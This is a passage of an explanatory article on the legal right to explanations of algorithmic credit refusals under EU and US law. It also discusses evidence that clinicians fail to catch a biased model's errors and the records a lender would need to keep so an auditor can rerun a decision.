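The first is the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026. According to SmarterArticles, whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. An applicant who scores 150 and is refused the loan because of an officer's doubts should be able to use this right.

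The second is Article 86 of the AI Act. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation therefore concerns the whole process, including any human part. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should disclose the system's purpose and the specific data it used, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights.

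Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general starting date. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the article in Chapter IX, and the amending law does not change it.

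The article probably can't help anyone yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This condition applies to every system that refuses someone a loan today, so it probably wouldn't help an applicant to argue that Annex III already names credit scoring. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a private lender might keep an old system outside the Act for much longer.

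Refitting a scorecard on newer loans may not count as a significant change of design under Article 111(2), even if it substantially changes an explanation. In the example, the lender's refitted scorecard kept the same three features and pass mark but put payment history ahead of utilisation for the applicant.

The third paragraph of Article 86, quoted in *Article 86 right to explanation of individual decision making*, also limits the article to cases where other EU law does not already provide the same right. With the credit directive in force, Article 86 may matter more for job applicants than for borrowers.

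### Specific and accurate reasons in the United States

US law requires less explanation but specifies its content more precisely. Regulation B, the federal rules on fair access to credit, requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender therefore can't cite a factor that its system ignored or omit one that was a principal reason. It doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

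In a 2022 circular on what this means for machine learning, the Bureau stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned them against picking the nearest phrase from its sample form when that phrase did not reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

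The withdrawal did not change the regulation. The official commentary in force since July 21, 2026 still contains the accuracy requirement, and it applies Regulation B to all methods of evaluating credit. A lender would struggle to argue from this text that a neural network is exempt. But applicants can no longer cite the regulator's public statement that it would reject such an argument, which may matter if lenders now expect less enforcement.

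| Duty | What the explanation covers | Standard | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation B | The principal reasons for the refusal | Accurate about the factors the lender actually scored or considered | 30 days to notify the applicant of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and its result, such as a credit profile | The procedure "actually applied", in intelligible form | On request |
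| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The assessment and its effect on the decision | Clear and comprehensible | On request, since November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful | On request, probably from December 2027 in practice |

None of these duties sets a limit on explanation error or a minimum agreement between repeated runs.

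### When two accurate letters disagree

Suppose the applicant with 110 points receives a letter that lists utilisation first, and a lawyer obtains a second explanation that lists payment history first. The legal consequences depend on why the two explanations differ.

In the US, Regulation B lets a lender explain a credit denial by comparing the applicant with either of two reference groups, people who barely passed or everyone who applied. The comparison determines which reasons are principal, and therefore which ones the lender may not leave out. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders from civil liability for anything they do in good faith in line with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary, and the comments on notices do not require a letter to name its reference group.

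The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment doesn't address reference groups. A lender usually needs a reference group to explain a score but not to calculate it, so two explanations that use different groups can both describe the procedure "actually applied". The lender can avoid comparing the applicant with an average of other people by stating how a change in the applicant's data would have changed the result, but it still has to choose which change to report.

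Neither the commentary nor the judgment addresses random seeds. The commentary lets lenders use other methods with "substantially similar" results, but that standard does not directly cover separate runs of one method. The sensible reading seems to be that sampling noise is not a defence. If an exact calculation ranks a factor first and a noisy run leaves it off the letter, the lender has omitted a principal reason. If two factors are practically tied for fourth place, a letter listing either one should be acceptable.

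Which model version to explain is easier to settle, up to a point, because words such as "actually scored" and "actually applied" tie the explanation to the system that made the decision. A lender that answers an old complaint by running the file through its new scorecard would be explaining the wrong model. For the same reason, neither rule requires an account of the reasons that would have come from other, equally accurate models.

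The lender's duties to an applicant who applies again are much less clear. The commentary provides for changes to models. For example, a lender whose scoring system uses applicants' age has to revalidate it often enough to keep it statistically sound, and must adjust it if it stops predicting risk. But the comments on notices don't require the lender to tell a returning applicant that the reasons differ because the model changed, and they don't make the first letter binding on later decisions. Even when a lender makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, the regulation does not require it to keep the offer open for any particular length of time.

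### What trained readers do with an explanation

These laws assume that people can use an accurate explanation once they have it. Some of the best evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether clinicians notice.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 457 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without help, then six with a model's predictions. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For three of the six cases, the researchers used a deliberately biased model.

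Without any predictions, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The table shows how far the predictions changed that, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions, and that difference was not statistically significant. The study used written cases and one kind of explanation, so it doesn't rule out that other explanations could have helped. Still, the participants were trained to read this kind of evidence, and most of the harm remained. A refused borrower given four short phrases is therefore unlikely to find a fault in a credit model.

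Article 86 would not cover most such systems anyway, because it applies only to high-risk systems on the Annex III list. Software that reads X-rays is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, which brings it under the Act's product rules instead.

Borrowers have one advantage over the clinicians, because they know the facts of their own case. A borrower who is given "card utilisation" as a reason but owes almost nothing on their cards can tell that something is wrong. But borrowers are poorly placed to notice a bad weight, an unsuitable reference group or a formula that the lender never used. Someone with access to the system has to check for those, and can do so only if the lender has kept what the check requires.

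### A record that someone else can rerun

Imagine that an auditor has to check the applicant's letter a year later, after the lender has refitted its scorecard. The table lists what the lender should have stored on the day of the decision:

| Entry | What it holds for this applicant | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The old scorecard, with the points for every band | The auditor can rerun only the new scorecard, which gives 108 points and a different top reason |
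| Inputs | The credit file as it stood that day, including 85 percent utilisation and where that figure came from | Nobody can tell whether the lender used a false figure, because the credit bureau's file has since changed |
| Target | A score of 110, a pass mark of 150, and no policy rule or human review | Nobody can tell whether the reasons describe the score, the refusal or an officer's judgment |
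| Reference data | Barely approved applicants, who average 65, 55 and 32 points | A comparison with all applicants puts payment history first, and the letter looks like a mistake |
| Explainer settings | Simple subtraction, on the points scale | For a complex model, the auditor can't tell an error from a different value function or output scale |
| Seed | None needed for a scorecard | For sampling software, the auditor can't reproduce the exact numbers |
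| Reason-code mapping | The utilisation feature becomes "card utilisation" | The numbers may be right while the phrase is wrong |

The last row is easy to neglect. Suppose the lender had mapped utilisation to "high card balances", and the applicant owed £425 on a single card with a £500 limit. Utilisation would be 85 percent, but the balance would be small. The attribution would be correct but the letter would still mislead, and an auditor who saw only the attribution would miss the problem.

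The seed is the easiest entry to do without. In the earlier example of two nearly equal contributions, a wrong order would be unsurprising after 100 draws per input but suspicious after 2,000. The auditor can judge this from the number of draws, which is part of the settings, without knowing the seed. A lost model or credit file has no such substitute.

Testing possible settings afterwards is a poor substitute for a record of the ones used. If the auditor has to guess among three model versions, three reference groups and two software settings, there are 18 explanations to try. Even if the top feature in each were picked at random from the three, the chance that at least one would match the letter's top reason is 1 − (2/3)¹⁸, or 99.9 percent. A lender that can choose the settings during a dispute can almost always find some that support the reason it gave.

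US record-keeping rules do not clearly require lenders to keep the model, the reference data or the explanation software. In most cases lenders must keep application records for 25 months after they notify the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's comments on the rules allow a lender that decides mechanically on data entered into a computer to keep those data instead of the complete written application. The lender also doesn't need a paper copy of a notice if it can regenerate the information in good time. Neither comment mentions the model, the reference data or the software.

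A lender could read this as permission to delete the old scorecard and keep the inputs and a copy of the letter. The applicant could then prove that the utilisation figure was false, but nobody could work out what the true figure would have changed. A lender that planned to regenerate the letter would need nearly the whole record, because running the stored inputs through the new scorecard would produce a different letter.

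The applicant can check the inputs and should know the score, the pass mark and what the lender compared the applicant with. They do not need to see everything in the record. The full scorecard may be a trade secret, and the reference data may describe other people. The procedure in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment suits those parts, because it lets the lender give them to an authority or court without publishing them.

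A successful rerun shows that the lender followed its own procedure, but not that the procedure was good. It still gives the applicant something specific to dispute. They can have the lender correct one input and repeat the calculation with everything else unchanged, or ask why it chose one reference group when another would have put a different reason first.

If one company calculates the score and another makes the decision, neither can reproduce a refusal alone. The credit agency has the model and its inputs, while the phone company has the cut-off and any rules of its own. They would have to agree in advance to keep both parts of the record under a common reference number. In CK's case, storing the score sent to the phone company with the version of the formula that produced it could have shown at the start that the score did not match the "equal weighting" explanation she was given.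 Instead, more than five years after a court had ruled in her favour, judges were still deciding what the agency had to tell her.
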